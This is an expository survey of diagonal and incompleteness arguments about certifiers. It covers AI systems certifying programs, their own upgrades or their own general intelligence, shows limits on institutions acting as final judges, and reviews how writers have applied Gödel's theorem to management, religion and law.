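Now suppose that A also certifies G. We can then give G the record of the run in which A certified it, together with G's own text. By step 3, G runs itself on this same input and puts "Not" in front of the result. Its output must therefore be identical to that output with "Not" added, which is impossible. So an accurate A never certifies G, even though G is well-behaved.

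Panigrahy and Sharan state this last step for every system, but it requires the system to be accurate. If A wrongly certifies G, then G calls itself forever on this input and has no output, so there is no contradiction. Their theorem still holds because it concerns only accurate systems.

G reads a record of A's run instead of running A, so the proof, unlike the simpler argument with e, works even if A sometimes runs forever. It also works if A is randomised, because a single possible run that ends in "well-behaved" is enough to produce the contradiction. A can be any program, including a large language model.

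### Why an outsider can settle the case

People who trust A can prove that G is well-behaved by the short argument above, whose only premise is that A is accurate. A may well be able to derive "if A is accurate, then G is well-behaved" by the same argument. But if A then output "well-behaved" without the condition, A would not be accurate.

Poonen describes a similar case in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A particular polynomial equation has no whole-number solutions if ZFC is consistent and proves only truths about whole numbers. ZFC proves this conditional statement but does not prove that the equation has no solutions. Someone reasoning outside ZFC who believes that it meets these conditions can conclude that the equation has none.

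So the outsider has an extra assumption, and need not be more intelligent than A. Another AI system that assumed A was accurate could certify G just as well as a person could. But if A is inaccurate, G may run forever on some input, in which case the outsider's conclusion would be false.

This makes the result more modest than the argument of John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who held that human minds surpass all machines because humans can see that Gödel's unprovable sentences are true. A central objection is that humans cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that a gap exists between an accurate system and the people who trust it. I think they are right, but this makes "human-level reasoning" a rather misleading name for what the system lacks. A system fails their definition if it misses a single program built around its own verdict, though they acknowledge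 that it could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. And if people trust the system only because of tests, the outsider's "provably correct solution" is only as reliable as those tests.

A's designers could add G to a list of approved programs or train a new system A′ to recognise it. But A′ is a different program, and the same construction gives a new G′ that A′ cannot certify. Adding a consistency axiom to PA has the same drawback.

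### Planning and searching a graph

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result about deciding whether programs stop to two standard tasks in AI. One is planning, where we are given a starting state, a goal and some permitted moves, and must either find a sequence of moves that reaches the goal or prove that none exists. Any run of a program can be turned into a planning problem. The states are snapshots of the computer's memory, each move is one step of the computation, and the goal is a snapshot in which the program has stopped.

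Suppose a program calls A to check whether the program itself will halt, then halts if A outputs "does not halt" and otherwise runs forever. An accurate A cannot output "does not halt", because the program would then halt. The program therefore runs forever, and the goal is unreachable. Anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines, but A cannot output it. In another version, a plan exists but A cannot establish that it does, provided that A always finishes, which its designers can ensure with a time limit.

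The second task is to find out whether one point in a finite network can be reached from another. This is decidable, because a computer can explore the whole network, but Panigrahy and Sharan show that it can still take A a very long time. For any number of steps T, a program can ask A whether it will still be running after T steps, then stop at once if A answers yes and run forever otherwise. If A answers yes with more than a few steps to spare, the program stops before step T, so the answer is wrong. An answer of no is also wrong, because the program then runs forever. An accurate A must therefore either run for nearly T steps or answer "don't know".

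If T is a trillion, A needs almost a trillion steps, about as many as it would take to run the program. The outsider's proof that the program will still be running is equally short for every T. This version matters because it shows that the subject also concerns real computers, which are finite. The obstacle here is time, and a system with enough of it could answer correctly.

### Systems that give probabilities

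An AI system might say only that a program will probably halt. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore replace accuracy with a form of calibration. A may abstain, but if it answers "halts" or "does not halt" with some probability p above zero, the actual probability of that outcome must be within 0.25 of p.

Their program runs A on the program's own text many times to estimate whether the probability of the answer "halts" is above one half. If it seems to be above, the program runs forever, and if below, it stops. The statistical test they use has an error rate of at most 1% whenever p is not exactly one half. There are then three cases to rule out:

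- If p is above 0.5, the program halts with probability at most 0.01. Calibration requires more than 0.25.
- If p is below 0.5 but not zero, the program halts with probability at least 0.99. Calibration allows less than 0.75.
- If p is exactly 0.5, the test itself finishes with probability at most 0.1, so the program halts no more often than that. Calibration requires at least 0.25.

So p must be zero. The program then halts with probability at least 0.99, and A never answers "halts".

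Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A always abstains on this program, which is slightly more than they prove. Their definition still lets A answer "does not halt" with a probability of up to 0.26, since that is within 0.25 of a true probability of 0.01. The definition is also stricter than the usual sense of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance, even if some of her forecasts are bad. Under Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, a system has to be roughly right about every program on which it doesn't abstain, including one designed to make it fail.

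### A limit based on information content

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses Kolmogorov complexity instead of a program that reverses a verdict. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while the results of a million random coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list itself can print it.

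Hasan encodes a single action of an AI system as a text x, which contains the system's input, its output and a safety policy. The text is compliant if the output satisfies the policy. Hasan also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, compliant texts make up at least some fixed positive fraction of all texts of that length. Short programs are too few to print more than a small share of long texts, so some compliant texts must have very high complexity.

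The theorem applies to any sound formal system whose proofs a computer can list. For every large enough number n, the system does not prove of any text x that "x is compliant and has complexity above n". Suppose it did for n = 1,000,000. We could then write a program that searches the system's proofs until it finds one of a statement of this form, and prints that x. The program must contain the rules of the system, which might take 10,000 bits, and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 more. So a program of little more than 10,000 bits would print x, although the system had proved that no program of a million bits or fewer can, and the system would be unsound.

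This proof is correct, but it does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given level of complexity. The proof never uses the policy. Without the words "x is compliant", it is Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem that a formal system cannot prove high complexity for particular texts. The system may still be able to prove that x is compliant even though it cannot prove that x is complex.

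Suppose a car's policy is never to set its speed above 30 km/h. However complex the camera image it receives as input, the verifier only has to compare the chosen speed with 30, and PA can prove the result of any such check. If no computer can check the policy in general, as with "the output must be a program that stops on every input", a sound verifier misses some compliant cases. But this already follows from the diagonal argument, whose counterexamples need not be much longer than the verifier.

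Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output instead of relying on a universal verifier. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Under Hasan's formal verifier, a case is already certifiable if any proof of compliance exists in the system. If the stronger conclusion were right, some compliant cases would have no such proof to attach.

### All programs and one program

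All these results show that every accurate certifier fails to approve some good program, but that program, e or G, depends on the certifier. Another certifier may handle it without difficulty, and there is no good program that every accurate certifier fails to approve.

Turing's and Rice's theorems concern procedures that must be right about all programs. Poonen points out that for a single program, there is always an algorithm that gives the correct answer, even if nobody knows which one. Either the procedure that always prints "yes" is correct, or the one that always prints "no" is. The same holds for any finite collection of programs. *Projected Entangled Pair States*, a 2018 physics paper, explains this by considering every possible table of yes-or-no answers to a finite list of questions. One of these tables must be entirely right.

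A certifier is a single program, so these theorems do not show that it must be wrong about itself, or even that it must abstain. For example, a certifier for "stops on every input" could compare each submitted program with its own text, approve it if they match, and otherwise answer "don't know". This certifier always stops, so it is right to approve itself, and it makes no other claims. But its approval gives us no reason to trust it, because a faulty program could also contain an instruction to approve its own text.

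To have such a reason, we need to know which of the constant answers is correct, and that can be hard even though one of them must be. Take a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA and stops if it finds one. If PA is consistent, the program never stops, so a procedure that always prints "does not stop" certifies it correctly. But PA cannot prove that this procedure is correct, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

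A correct procedure can exist for an infinite family of questions even when we cannot identify it. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi, 2026) gives an example from quantum physics. The models are square grids of particles, with a fixed rule for the energy of each pair of neighbours. A model is "frustration-free" if all the pairs can have their lowest energy at the same time, whatever the size of the grid. Each particle has d basic states, and there are infinitely many models for each d.

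Shiraishi proves that for every d there is a cutoff size such that any model that passes the test on a grid of that size passes it on all grids. So for each d there is a correct, total procedure that checks one finite grid. But Shiraishi encodes a search for contradictions in ZFC into the rules for neighbouring particles, which gives a model that is frustration-free exactly when ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that this model is frustration-free.

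These results are compatible because no algorithm finds a valid cutoff for every d. For the value of d in Shiraishi's special model, ZFC proves that some cutoff exists, but if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that any particular number is a valid cutoff.

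## The case that no machine or institution can be its own final judge

A final judge is one whose verdicts nobody needs to check. To qualify, it would have to decide every question put to it correctly, making it a total and exact certifier. Rice's theorem rules out such certifiers for every nontrivial extensional property of programs. Some writers conclude from this that no AI system, court or regulator can be the final judge of its own reliability.

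The argument is most persuasive when the people being judged can find out how the judge decides. Suppose a regulator publishes the exact test it uses to approve trading programs. As with the prime testers, a firm can write a program that makes the verdict wrong by running the test on its own text and breaking the rules only if the test approves it. A better test doesn't help, because the firm can write a new program that runs the new test instead. Adding a second regulator with a published procedure for correcting the first doesn't help either, because the program can run both procedures and behave contrary to the final verdict. The regulator could avoid mistakes by abstaining in doubtful cases, but then someone else has to decide whether to approve the program.

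In *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, Alpay and Alakkad (2025) use a program of this kind to argue against publishing audit rules in full. They claim that the program passes the audit and then misbehaves, because if it failed, it would behave well and would therefore have passed. But an audit that reads a program's text can fail a well-behaved program, so the construction shows only that the audit either passes a bad program or fails a good one. For example, an audit that fails every program outside a list of known good ones would wrongly reject the firm's program but never approve a bad one.

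### The theorem and its premises

The fullest statement of this view is Spivack's series of self-published papers, all of which he summarises in *Full Abstracts*. The central one here is Paper 30, "Second Incompleteness for Self-Certifying Learners". In his essays, he calls its main result the Self-Trust Incompleteness Theorem.

The theorem is about a class of procedures, such as all those a computer can carry out. A certifier is "internal" if it belongs to the class. The class contains no total and exact certifier for a claim if three conditions hold:

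1. The claim is nontrivial and extensional, as in Rice's theorem.
2. The class has *anti-decider closure*. If it contains a certifier, it also contains the procedure that replaces every item the certifier approves with a particular bad item, and every other item with a particular good one.
3. The class satisfies a *fixed-point premise*. For every procedure in the class that turns items into items, there is some item that behaves just like the one the procedure turns it into.

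Applying the fixed-point premise to the replacing procedure gives an item that is bad exactly when the certifier approves it, like program e in the argument about prime testers.

Spivack calls a system diagonal-capable if the procedures it can represent are closed under the self-substitution step of the diagonal lemma. Paper 28 proves that this closure is enough to supply the fixed points, but they can also exist without it. The paper's example of a class without the closure contains only the identity function on whole numbers. Every number is a fixed point of that function because the function leaves it unchanged, even though the diagonal construction cannot produce one.

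The theorem is correct. For ordinary programs it is Rice's theorem, and the abstract version shows that the same proof works for any other class that meets the conditions. It only loosely resembles Gödel's second theorem, which the paper's title suggests, because Paper 30 concerns verdicts on every item in a collection rather than one sentence about one system. The restriction to "internal" certifiers is also weaker than it sounds. An outside auditor who relies on a computer program is using a certifier from the same class as the system's own subroutines, so the theorem limits both equally.

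### When the fixed-point premise fails

Paper 30 also shows that total internal certifiers can exist without the fixed-point premise. Spivack's toy example is the claim "n = 0" about whole numbers, with every function allowed as a certifier. The function that returns yes for 0 and no for every other number is total and exact. The theorem does not apply because the replacing procedure can turn 0 into 1 and every other number into 0, leaving no number unchanged.

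Spivack also sketches a case from machine learning, in which a certifier must decide whether a hypothesis fits a finite dataset of, say, 1,000 examples. If the hypotheses are neural networks of a fixed size, the certifier can run each network on every example and compare its answers with the correct ones. But if the hypotheses can be any programs, some of them never answer, and "fits the data" becomes a nontrivial extensional property. Rice's theorem then rules out a total and exact certifier even for a dataset with one example. Certification therefore depends on restricting the hypotheses, however small the dataset is.

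Even when the fixed-point premise fails, a class may have no exact certifier. For example, a class whose only certifier approves everything has no exact certifier for any nontrivial claim.

### Certifying one's own upgrades

In Paper 32, the items to be certified are upgrades that an agent might make to itself, and the claim about each is that it is good in some nontrivial, extensional sense. By the theorem of Paper 30, no diagonal-capable agent has a total and exact internal certifier for its upgrades.

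Reflexive Reality's essay on the two papers draws a much stronger conclusion, that in a chain of self-improvements no version can ever guarantee that the next is safe. This doesn't follow. Suppose an agent accepts a new version only if nothing but the comments has changed, and comments have no effect when the program runs. If the old version was safe, so is the new one. A more useful agent might also accept a faster sorting routine after proving that it always returns the same lists as the old one. Paper 32 proves that such an agent must miss some good upgrades, but it can still be right about every upgrade it accepts.

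### Turning an institution into sets

Paper 31 extends the theory to groups of verifiers, and Paper 40 extends it to institutions. In *No Institution Can Be the Final Judge*, Spivack applies the results to courts, peer review and AI governance. He models an institution as a set of *roles*, which are kinds of verifier, and an *aggregation rule*, which turns their verdicts into the institution's verdict. Each role has a coverage set, the claims on which it reaches a correct verdict. Spivack calls the aggregation rule admissible if it never produces a verdict on a claim where every role abstains.

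Suppose a medicines agency must check six claims about a new drug. It employs a chemist, a statistician and a lawyer, who never give a wrong verdict but often abstain. The agency adopts any verdict that one of them gives.

| Claim | Chemist | Statistician | Lawyer | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Each tablet contains the stated dose | decides | abstains | abstains | decides |
| 2. The tablets keep for two years | decides | abstains | abstains | decides |
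| 3. The trial measured blood levels accurately | decides | decides | abstains | decides |
| 4. Patients did better on the drug than on a placebo | abstains | decides | abstains | decides |
| 5. The leaflet meets the legal requirements | abstains | abstains | decides | decides |
| 6. The factory has a valid licence | abstains | abstains | abstains | abstains |

The chemist covers three claims, more than either colleague, while the agency covers five. Spivack calls this strict improvement, meaning that the group covers more than any of its members does alone. If the agency replaced the statistician and the lawyer with two more chemists who covered the same claims as the first, it would cover only three.

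Spivack's diversity theorem is the general form of this observation. A group with an admissible rule can cover at most the union of its members' coverage sets. If those sets are identical, the union is the same set, so strict improvement requires at least two different coverage sets. The argument uses only unions of sets and does not need fixed points, programs or self-reference. It therefore holds even for six claims about a drug, where Rice's theorem does not apply because a list of the six correct answers would be a total and exact certifier.

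Different coverage sets are necessary but not sufficient. A trainee who covers only claims 1 and 2 has a different coverage set from the chemist but adds nothing to it. The agency's decision rule also matters. Under a majority rule, the agency would decide only claim 3, and under a unanimity rule it would decide nothing.

The theorem also depends on verifiers always being right within their coverage. Suppose instead that three inspectors with the same training each judge a claim correctly 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right about 90% of the time, so adding identical inspectors does help. The theorem could be defended by saying that the three inspectors have different coverage sets on any given day because they make different mistakes. Repeating the same test would then count as diversity, which would make the theorem a poor argument for bringing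 in different kinds of institution.

### Why k regions need k roles

Paper 40 also gives a lower bound on the number of roles. If we divide the claims into k regions and each role can cover claims from only one region, covering all the claims requires at least k roles.

In the example, we could divide the six claims into chemistry (1 and 2), the trial (3 and 4) and law (5 and 6). The chemist's expertise extends into the trial, so suppose she stops judging claim 3. Two roles can then reach at most two regions, so the agency needs at least three. Even three roles will not cover every claim unless the lawyer also learns to check factory licences.

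The number three comes entirely from the assumption that nobody can work in two regions. One role would be enough if one person could check all six claims, and six would be needed if each verifier could check only one. The number of regions depends on what the available verifiers can do, which someone has to find out by examining them. Spivack's *Why Diversity Is Not Just Good — It Is Structurally Necessary* calls the bound "computable from the structure of the claim domain", but the claims alone don't determine it.

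### The group as one system

Spivack uses the diagonal argument to prove that a group of verifiers together with its aggregation rule has the same limit as a single verifier, if we treat the whole as one diagonal-capable system. For example, if three programs check claims and a fourth combines their verdicts, a single program can do the work of all four, and that program cannot be a total and exact certifier.

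The "no universal final judge" theorem of Paper 40 therefore applies to a network of a hundred institutions as much as to one, provided that the network as a whole meets the premises. Adding roles can increase such a network's coverage, but no finite number of roles makes it complete. The bound of k roles still holds, but it concerns full coverage, which is impossible under the premises. The barrier is absent where full coverage is possible, as in the case of the medicines agency.

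This is good support for the claim that no final judge exists. It also counts against using diversity to avoid the problem, because a diverse group still has gaps in what it can judge.

### Where the essays go beyond the abstracts

In *No Institution Can Be the Final Judge*, Spivack argues that no single global body for AI governance can be a final judge, and that the theorem therefore requires institutional diversity. The first claim follows if the body meets the theorem's premises. But the theorem does not show that diversity is required, because a diverse collection of bodies cannot be a final judge either if it meets the same premises.

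The essays also use the word "external" without support from the abstracts. According to Reflexive Reality, strict improvement is possible only through diverse *external* evaluators. But the abstracts of Papers 31 and 32 require only that the verifiers have different coverage sets. Two modules inside the same AI system could meet this condition, while hiring two outside auditors would not be enough if they had the same blind spots. In *Why Diversity Is Not Just Good*, Spivack asks for coverage sets that do not overlap at all, but the abstract requires only that they not be identical. The agency covers more than either the chemist or the statistician alone, even though the two overlap on claim 3.

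Some of the remarks about AI in Reflexive Reality are mistaken. The essay gives "the model outputs some token" as an example of a trivial property, to which the theorem does not apply. But some programs output something and others run forever without any output, so among programs in general this property is nontrivial and extensional, and no certifier for it can be both total and exact. The essay also describes the barrier as getting tighter as AI systems become more capable, but the theorem has no measure of tightness. Once a class meets the premises, it has no perfect certifier, and a more capable system in the class may well have an imperfect one with much better coverage.

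The essay is right that an AI system's statement "I am aligned" is poor evidence of alignment, though this needs no theorem, since any program can print those words. It acknowledges that the result does not make AI safety impossible and that people can still specify and check bounded properties. But it leaves out Paper 30's positive result that total self-certification is sometimes possible when the fixed-point premise fails.

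### Publication and the Lean proofs

Spivack's index of the series lists 93 papers, numbered 00 to 92. He deposits them on Zenodo, an open repository that does not referee uploads, and links to the Lean code on Zenodo and GitHub. The index lists no journal publication or referee's report, so readers have to assess the arguments themselves. This is not hard for Paper 30, because its proof is only a few lines long.

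The rest of the series is far more ambitious. Spivack claims to derive the Standard Model's forces and three generations of particles from the requirement that a universe be self-contained. In other papers, Spivack claims to prove that the Born rule, which gives the probabilities in quantum mechanics, is the only possible one, and to dissolve the hard problem of consciousness. *Introducing My Formal Research Program* also describes Paper 26 as a single theorem that subsumes the results of Gödel, Turing, Kleene, Tarski and Löb. This last claim is the least surprising, because William Lawvere published a general fixed-point theorem in 1969, and Alpay and Alakkad list Cantor's theorem and a form of the diagonal lemma among its corollaries.

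Paper 30 does not depend on the claims about physics and consciousness, so they are no reason to reject it. But Spivack presents all of these results as machine-checked, and how much that means needs explaining.

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from the formal definitions and premises. This is valuable because Lean catches mistakes that people make in long proofs. But Lean's acceptance does not establish that a definition named "institution" describes a court, or that any court satisfies the premises. Lean would even accept a theorem whose premises contradict each other. Similarly, Lean can check that every universe satisfying certain axioms has a certain feature, but physicists would still have to find out whether ours satisfies them.

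Spivack reports that the proofs for Papers 30, 31, 32 and 40 use no custom axioms and contain no "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof in Lean. On the same page of abstracts, he states a zero-sorry policy for the whole series but reports three in Paper 39 and one in Paper 49, which treats the universe as an institution that audits itself. A proof without custom axioms can still depend on assumptions, because an author can write an assumption into the theorem as a condition, as with the fixed-point premise.

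For ordinary programs, Spivack removes this condition by using a fixed-point theorem from Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics for Lean. This gives a version of Rice's theorem with no unproved premises. For institutions, the abstract of Paper 40 keeps both the fixed-point premise and anti-decider closure as conditions. Anyone who applies the theorem to a court must therefore argue that the court meets both conditions, and the Lean code does not help with that.

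### Certifying general intelligence

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, asks whether an AI system can certify that it is an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Majumdar defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance, and limits on computing time, memory and other resources. An agent qualifies if it meets a fixed list of conditions, such as reaching a given score on all but a small share of the tasks. Since these conditions depend only on how the agent behaves, Majumdar infers from Rice's theorem that no total computable procedure correctly decides which agents qualify and, as a corollary, that no agent can contain such a procedure.

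Rice's theorem is about all programs, including those that never stop, but Majumdar's agents must stay within fixed limits. Suppose there are ten tasks, each with a limit of a million steps. A certifier can run any agent on all ten, trying every possible sequence of random choices if the agent makes any, and then calculate whether it meets the conditions. This certifier is total, computable and exact, so Majumdar's theorem fails in this case even though its stated hypotheses hold.

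A weaker result still holds, which is that no exact certifier can be quick enough for an agent to run it and have enough time left to do its tasks well. If one were, an agent could run it on itself and do the opposite of the verdict, performing badly if approved and well if rejected. Panigrahy and Sharan found much the same for programs with a time limit. The result comes close to Majumdar's conclusion about agents with limited resources, but it does not rule out an outside examiner with more resources.

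Majumdar states in the paper's summary that an agent with finite resources cannot certify its own AGI. The corollary does not show this either, because it concerns a procedure that gives the right answer for every agent, while an agent that certifies itself needs the right answer only about itself.

Majumdar also calls schemes for recursive self-improvement "ill-posed" if they rely on an agent certifying itself or its successor as an AGI. This criticism is fair for a scheme that needs a correct answer about every possible successor. But if a scheme keeps the current version whenever it fails to establish that a successor qualifies, it needs only a sound certifier.

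### Policies that endorse their own verdicts

Alpay and Alakkad focus mainly on organisations that promise to disclose everything. Their first theorem is that no expressive, consistent system has a total and sound predicate meaning "this statement is disclosed and true". As stated, this is false, because a predicate that applies to no statement is both total and sound, like a certifier that rejects everything. Their proof also requires the predicate to apply to every statement the system can prove, but they do not list this as a condition.

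Alpay and Alakkad get closer to the problem of self-judgment when they apply Löb's theorem to a policy that endorses claims by proving them. For such a policy, "the policy endorses P" behaves like □P and satisfies D1, D2 and D3. If the policy can prove "if I endorse P, then P is true", then by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and so will endorse it. They call this a self-endorsement hazard and warn that someone could exploit it by submitting a risky claim that becomes true once the policy endorses it.

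Löb's theorem is correct, but the paper's proof of it is invalid. The proof derives □P → □P, which holds for every sentence P, and then infers □P from it. The same step would show that the policy endorses everything. The proof then goes from □P to P by citing D1, which permits only the step from P to □P. It also never uses a self-referential sentence like L, which Löb's argument depends on.

The hazard is real, though it differs slightly from how they describe it. A rating agency that publishes whatever it can prove could cause a bank to fail. Suppose the agency can prove that if it endorses the claim "depositors will empty this bank by Friday", frightened depositors will withdraw their money and make the claim true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the claim itself, so it publishes the claim and the bank fails. The bank might have survived if the agency had followed a different rule and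 kept quiet.

The agency's claim is true, since depositors do empty the bank, but the agency is wrong to treat a proof as a sufficient reason to publish. Alpay and Alakkad recommend that policies require external or independent justification. This would not save the bank, because an outside analyst who knew the agency's rule could prove the claim too. The agency would do better to consider the consequences of publishing.

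For most claims a certifier judges, endorsement does not help make the claim true. A bridge does not become stronger when an inspector approves it. If the inspector's reasoning satisfies Löb's conditions, she can prove "if I certify that this bridge will carry 40 tonnes, it will" only if she can already prove that it will carry 40 tonnes.

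## The case that the step from logic to institutions is only an analogy

A theorem about certifiers applies to an institution only if the institution meets the theorem's premises. Spivack's proofs assume that institutions do, as did most people who applied incompleteness to organisations before him in management, political theory and law. Critics reply that an organisation resembles a formal system only loosely, so the theorems prove nothing about it.

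### Factories and religions

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations. He argued that any control system works in some language, that by Gödel's theorem this language leaves some questions undecided, and that the system therefore needs something outside it, working in a richer language, to settle them. He called this the principle of completion from without. It dates from the period of his early books, *Cybernetics and Management* and *Decision and Control*, which Metaphorum's *Stafford Beer Bibliography to January 1994* (2022) dates to 1959 and 1966.

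Suppose a steelworks schedules its orders with a program that knows the cost and delivery date of each one. The program puts a small order last, even though it comes from a firm that might become the steelworks' largest customer, and a manager has to step in. Beer was surely right that companies need people who can overrule such a program, but this need has little to do with Gödel. The sentences that Peano arithmetic leaves undecided are ones it can state but can neither prove nor refute, whereas the scheduling program fails because it has no term for future customers, which a programmer could add.

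Andrew Pickering's history of Beer's work, *The science of the unknowable*, suggests a better reason for the principle. Pickering reads all of Beer's projects as expressing the view that no amount of knowledge gives us control of the world, which may surprise us at any time. An organisation that accepts this will stay open to outside information, and would have the same reason to do so even if PA could settle every question about numbers. Yolles (2004), in *Implications for Beer's ontological system/metasystem dichotomy*, keeps the link with Gödel by proposing to explore Beer's own achievements "externally", but the word there seems to mean little more than "from outside".

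In *Rhétorique de l'incarnation*, a lecture on Christianity, the French political writer Régis Debray makes the bolder claim that no system can close itself using only the elements inside it. He calls this "incompleteness" in honour of Gödel. He argues that a group lasts only if it marks itself off from its surroundings, which it can do only by referring to something beyond itself, such as a founder, a chief or a scripture. The group holds this outside point sacred. Debray concludes that the phrase "religious community" is redundant, because every community is religious in this sense.

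Nothing in Gödel's theorem corresponds to "closing". Peano arithmetic (PA) already has an exact boundary, since a computer can check whether any given text is one of its axioms or proofs. But PA can neither prove nor refute certain sentences. Adding one axiom settles any one of them, and the new axiom need not be higher or more sacred than the others.

Debray calls his principle mathematical logic, but he doesn't treat it like a theorem. He worries that Protestantism seems to be an exception to his wider account of religion, because it survived after dispensing with saints and many other intermediaries between believers and God. That worry makes sense for a theory about how groups behave. Historians can test such a theory, and Gödel's theorem doesn't make it any more or less likely to be true.

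### Undecidable propositions of law

American law professors took up the idea around 1990. Some members of the Critical Legal Studies movement cited Gödel to support their argument that legal rules do not determine how judges decide cases.

*Some Lessons About the Law From Self-Referential Problems in Mathematics* (Rogers and Molzon, 1992), written by a lawyer and a mathematician, sets out the comparison in detail. They describe a legal system as a set of rules of the form "if these facts hold, this must happen", and replace mathematical truth with what a court with jurisdiction would decide. They assume that the rules are consistent, and compare a judge who misapplies them to a person who adds up wrongly. Some legal rules are about other rules, such as the rule that a bill becomes law after a majority vote, so law can refer to itself, as arithmetic can once sentences have numbers. Rogers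 and Molzon conclude that every legal system contains rules of law that nobody can derive within it, and that it is unfair to criticise any particular constitution on this ground.

One of Rogers and Molzon's examples comes from disputes that involve two states. Under state A's rules, the court must apply the law of state B, including B's rules about which state's law to apply. But those rules refer the court back to A's law, which refers it back to B's. Lawyers call this renvoi. It resembles a pair of sentences that refer to each other. But Gödel's unprovable sentence is true if PA is consistent, while in renvoi the instructions never end and there is no correct answer that the rules fail to reach. Rogers and Molzon themselves say that changing one of the two rules would resolve it. Adding an axiom to PA, by contrast, always leaves another gap.

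They also write that Gödel's theorem "by analogy proves" that all systems of law permit undecidable propositions. An analogy can suggest this but not prove it. A proof would require a definition of legal derivation precise enough for a computer to check, and they do not give one.

Brown and Greenberg (1992), in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Law*, avoid this difficulty by considering formalised versions of the law. They argue that any reasonably powerful formalisation leaves some constructible proposition unresolved. This is plausible if the formalisation is consistent and contains enough arithmetic. But they conclude that nobody can automate legal reasoning, which must ultimately depend on human judgment and intuition. One unresolved proposition is not enough to show this. A program that decided every parking dispute correctly and left open only a specially built sentence about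 numbers would have automated parking law. The theorem also gives no reason to think that a human judge would do better with that sentence.

In a reply titled *Godel and Langdell*, Dow (1993) argued that legal and mathematical reasoning are fundamentally dissimilar. He thinks that law does not resolve disputes mechanically because it consists of several separate sets of norms, and judges have to choose among them. For example, if a newspaper publishes a politician's medical records, privacy norms and free speech norms may give opposite answers.

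Dorf (2003), in *Legal Indeterminacy and Institutional Design*, starts from the observation that legal rules frequently fail to settle concrete disputes. Gödel's theorem is a poor explanation of that frequency, because it guarantees only that some unusual sentences are undecided. A by-law that bans vehicles from a park may leave it unclear whether a child may ride a scooter there, because "vehicle" is a vague word. It would be just as vague in a legal system without arithmetic or self-reference.

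### Amending the amendment clause

Suppose a constitution's amendment clause requires a two-thirds vote of the legislature, and the legislature votes by two-thirds to change the requirement to three-quarters. The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought that this was a contradiction. In his view, the new rule follows from the old one as a conclusion follows from a premise. But the new rule contradicts the old one, under which a two-thirds vote is enough, and a valid argument cannot lead from consistent premises to a conclusion that contradicts them.

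Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, agrees that this is a contradiction but denies that it makes the amendment unlawful. He reports that self-amendment has occurred in 47 of the 50 American states and that lawyers do not find it controversial. He argues that an illogical statute can still be law, just as an immoral one can, because legal validity depends on social practice. He rejects the idea, which he thinks law schools sometimes convey, that law is "a formal system cursed with content".

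This is a serious problem for the comparison with PA. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so if law were a formal system and Suber is right that it contains contradictions, one could prove that every defendant is guilty and also that every defendant is innocent, but courts draw neither conclusion. Rogers and Molzon avoid this problem by insisting that law is consistent. They explain apparent conflicts by differences of date or jurisdiction, and suggest that a precise definition of consistency would remove Ross's contradiction too. They may be right, but a consistent body of rules can still be too informal for Gödel's theorem to apply.

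In *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, Suber adds some practical differences between logic and law. Logicians have waited two thousand years for an adequate solution to the liar paradox ("this very statement is false"), while lawyers often have to resolve a paradox by a deadline and make do with a provisional answer. Lawyers also depend on certain officials to declare a paradoxical law void, whereas any logician may declare a paradoxical sentence meaningless.

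Suber does not reject formal models of law altogether. He compares them to polygons drawn inside a circle, which come closer to the circle as they gain sides. The comparison also shows why a theorem about the model may not hold for law, since even a polygon with very many sides has corners that the circle lacks.

### The critics

The French philosopher Jacques Bouveresse attacked Debray at length in *Prodiges et vertiges de l'analogie* (1999). He objected that Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, and a society is not one. He also criticized writers who take a technical result, drop the conditions that make it true, and apply the rest to politics with the authority of a proof, then claim the right to use a metaphor when a logician protests. Some years later, in *Philosophie du langage et de la connaissance*, a summary of his lectures on Gödel, he remarked that the most aberrant uses of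 the theorems were still current. In the summary of a later course, he suggested that the great impression the theorems made did not necessarily reflect what was really unexpected in them.

The physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont also discuss Debray's use of the theorem in *Fashionable Nonsense* (1998), which has a chapter on abuses of Gödel's theorem and set theory. They object that the theorem has no logical connection with sociology, so anyone who applies it to social groups needs a separate argument. An online reviewer of the book, published in Britain as *Intellectual Impostures*, comments that pointing out specific errors in this area is "so easy as to be pointless".

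Jean-Yves Girard's *Le théorème de Gödel ou une soirée avec M. Homais* makes the objection in a comic dialogue. Homais, the pompous pharmacist from *Madame Bovary*, announces that according to Debray, Gödel's theorem destroys the idea of a system. His companion asks what kind of system, and is relieved to hear that Homais means only a mathematical one, a formal theory.

Torkel Franzén, a Swedish logician, gave a more careful version in *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005). He pointed out that the theorem guarantees only an undecided statement of *arithmetic*. If someone turned the tax code into a consistent formal system that included PA, the theorem would imply that some statement about numbers was undecided, but not that any taxpayer's bill was. Franzén noted that when people call constitutions and holy books incomplete, they mean that these texts leave some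 matters out, which is clear without a theorem.

Some people who like the comparison accept much of this. Garon's thesis *Fuller and Godel* uses Gödel's philosophical views to criticise legal positivism, but Garon concedes that incompleteness, as stated, applies only to formal systems and so not to law.

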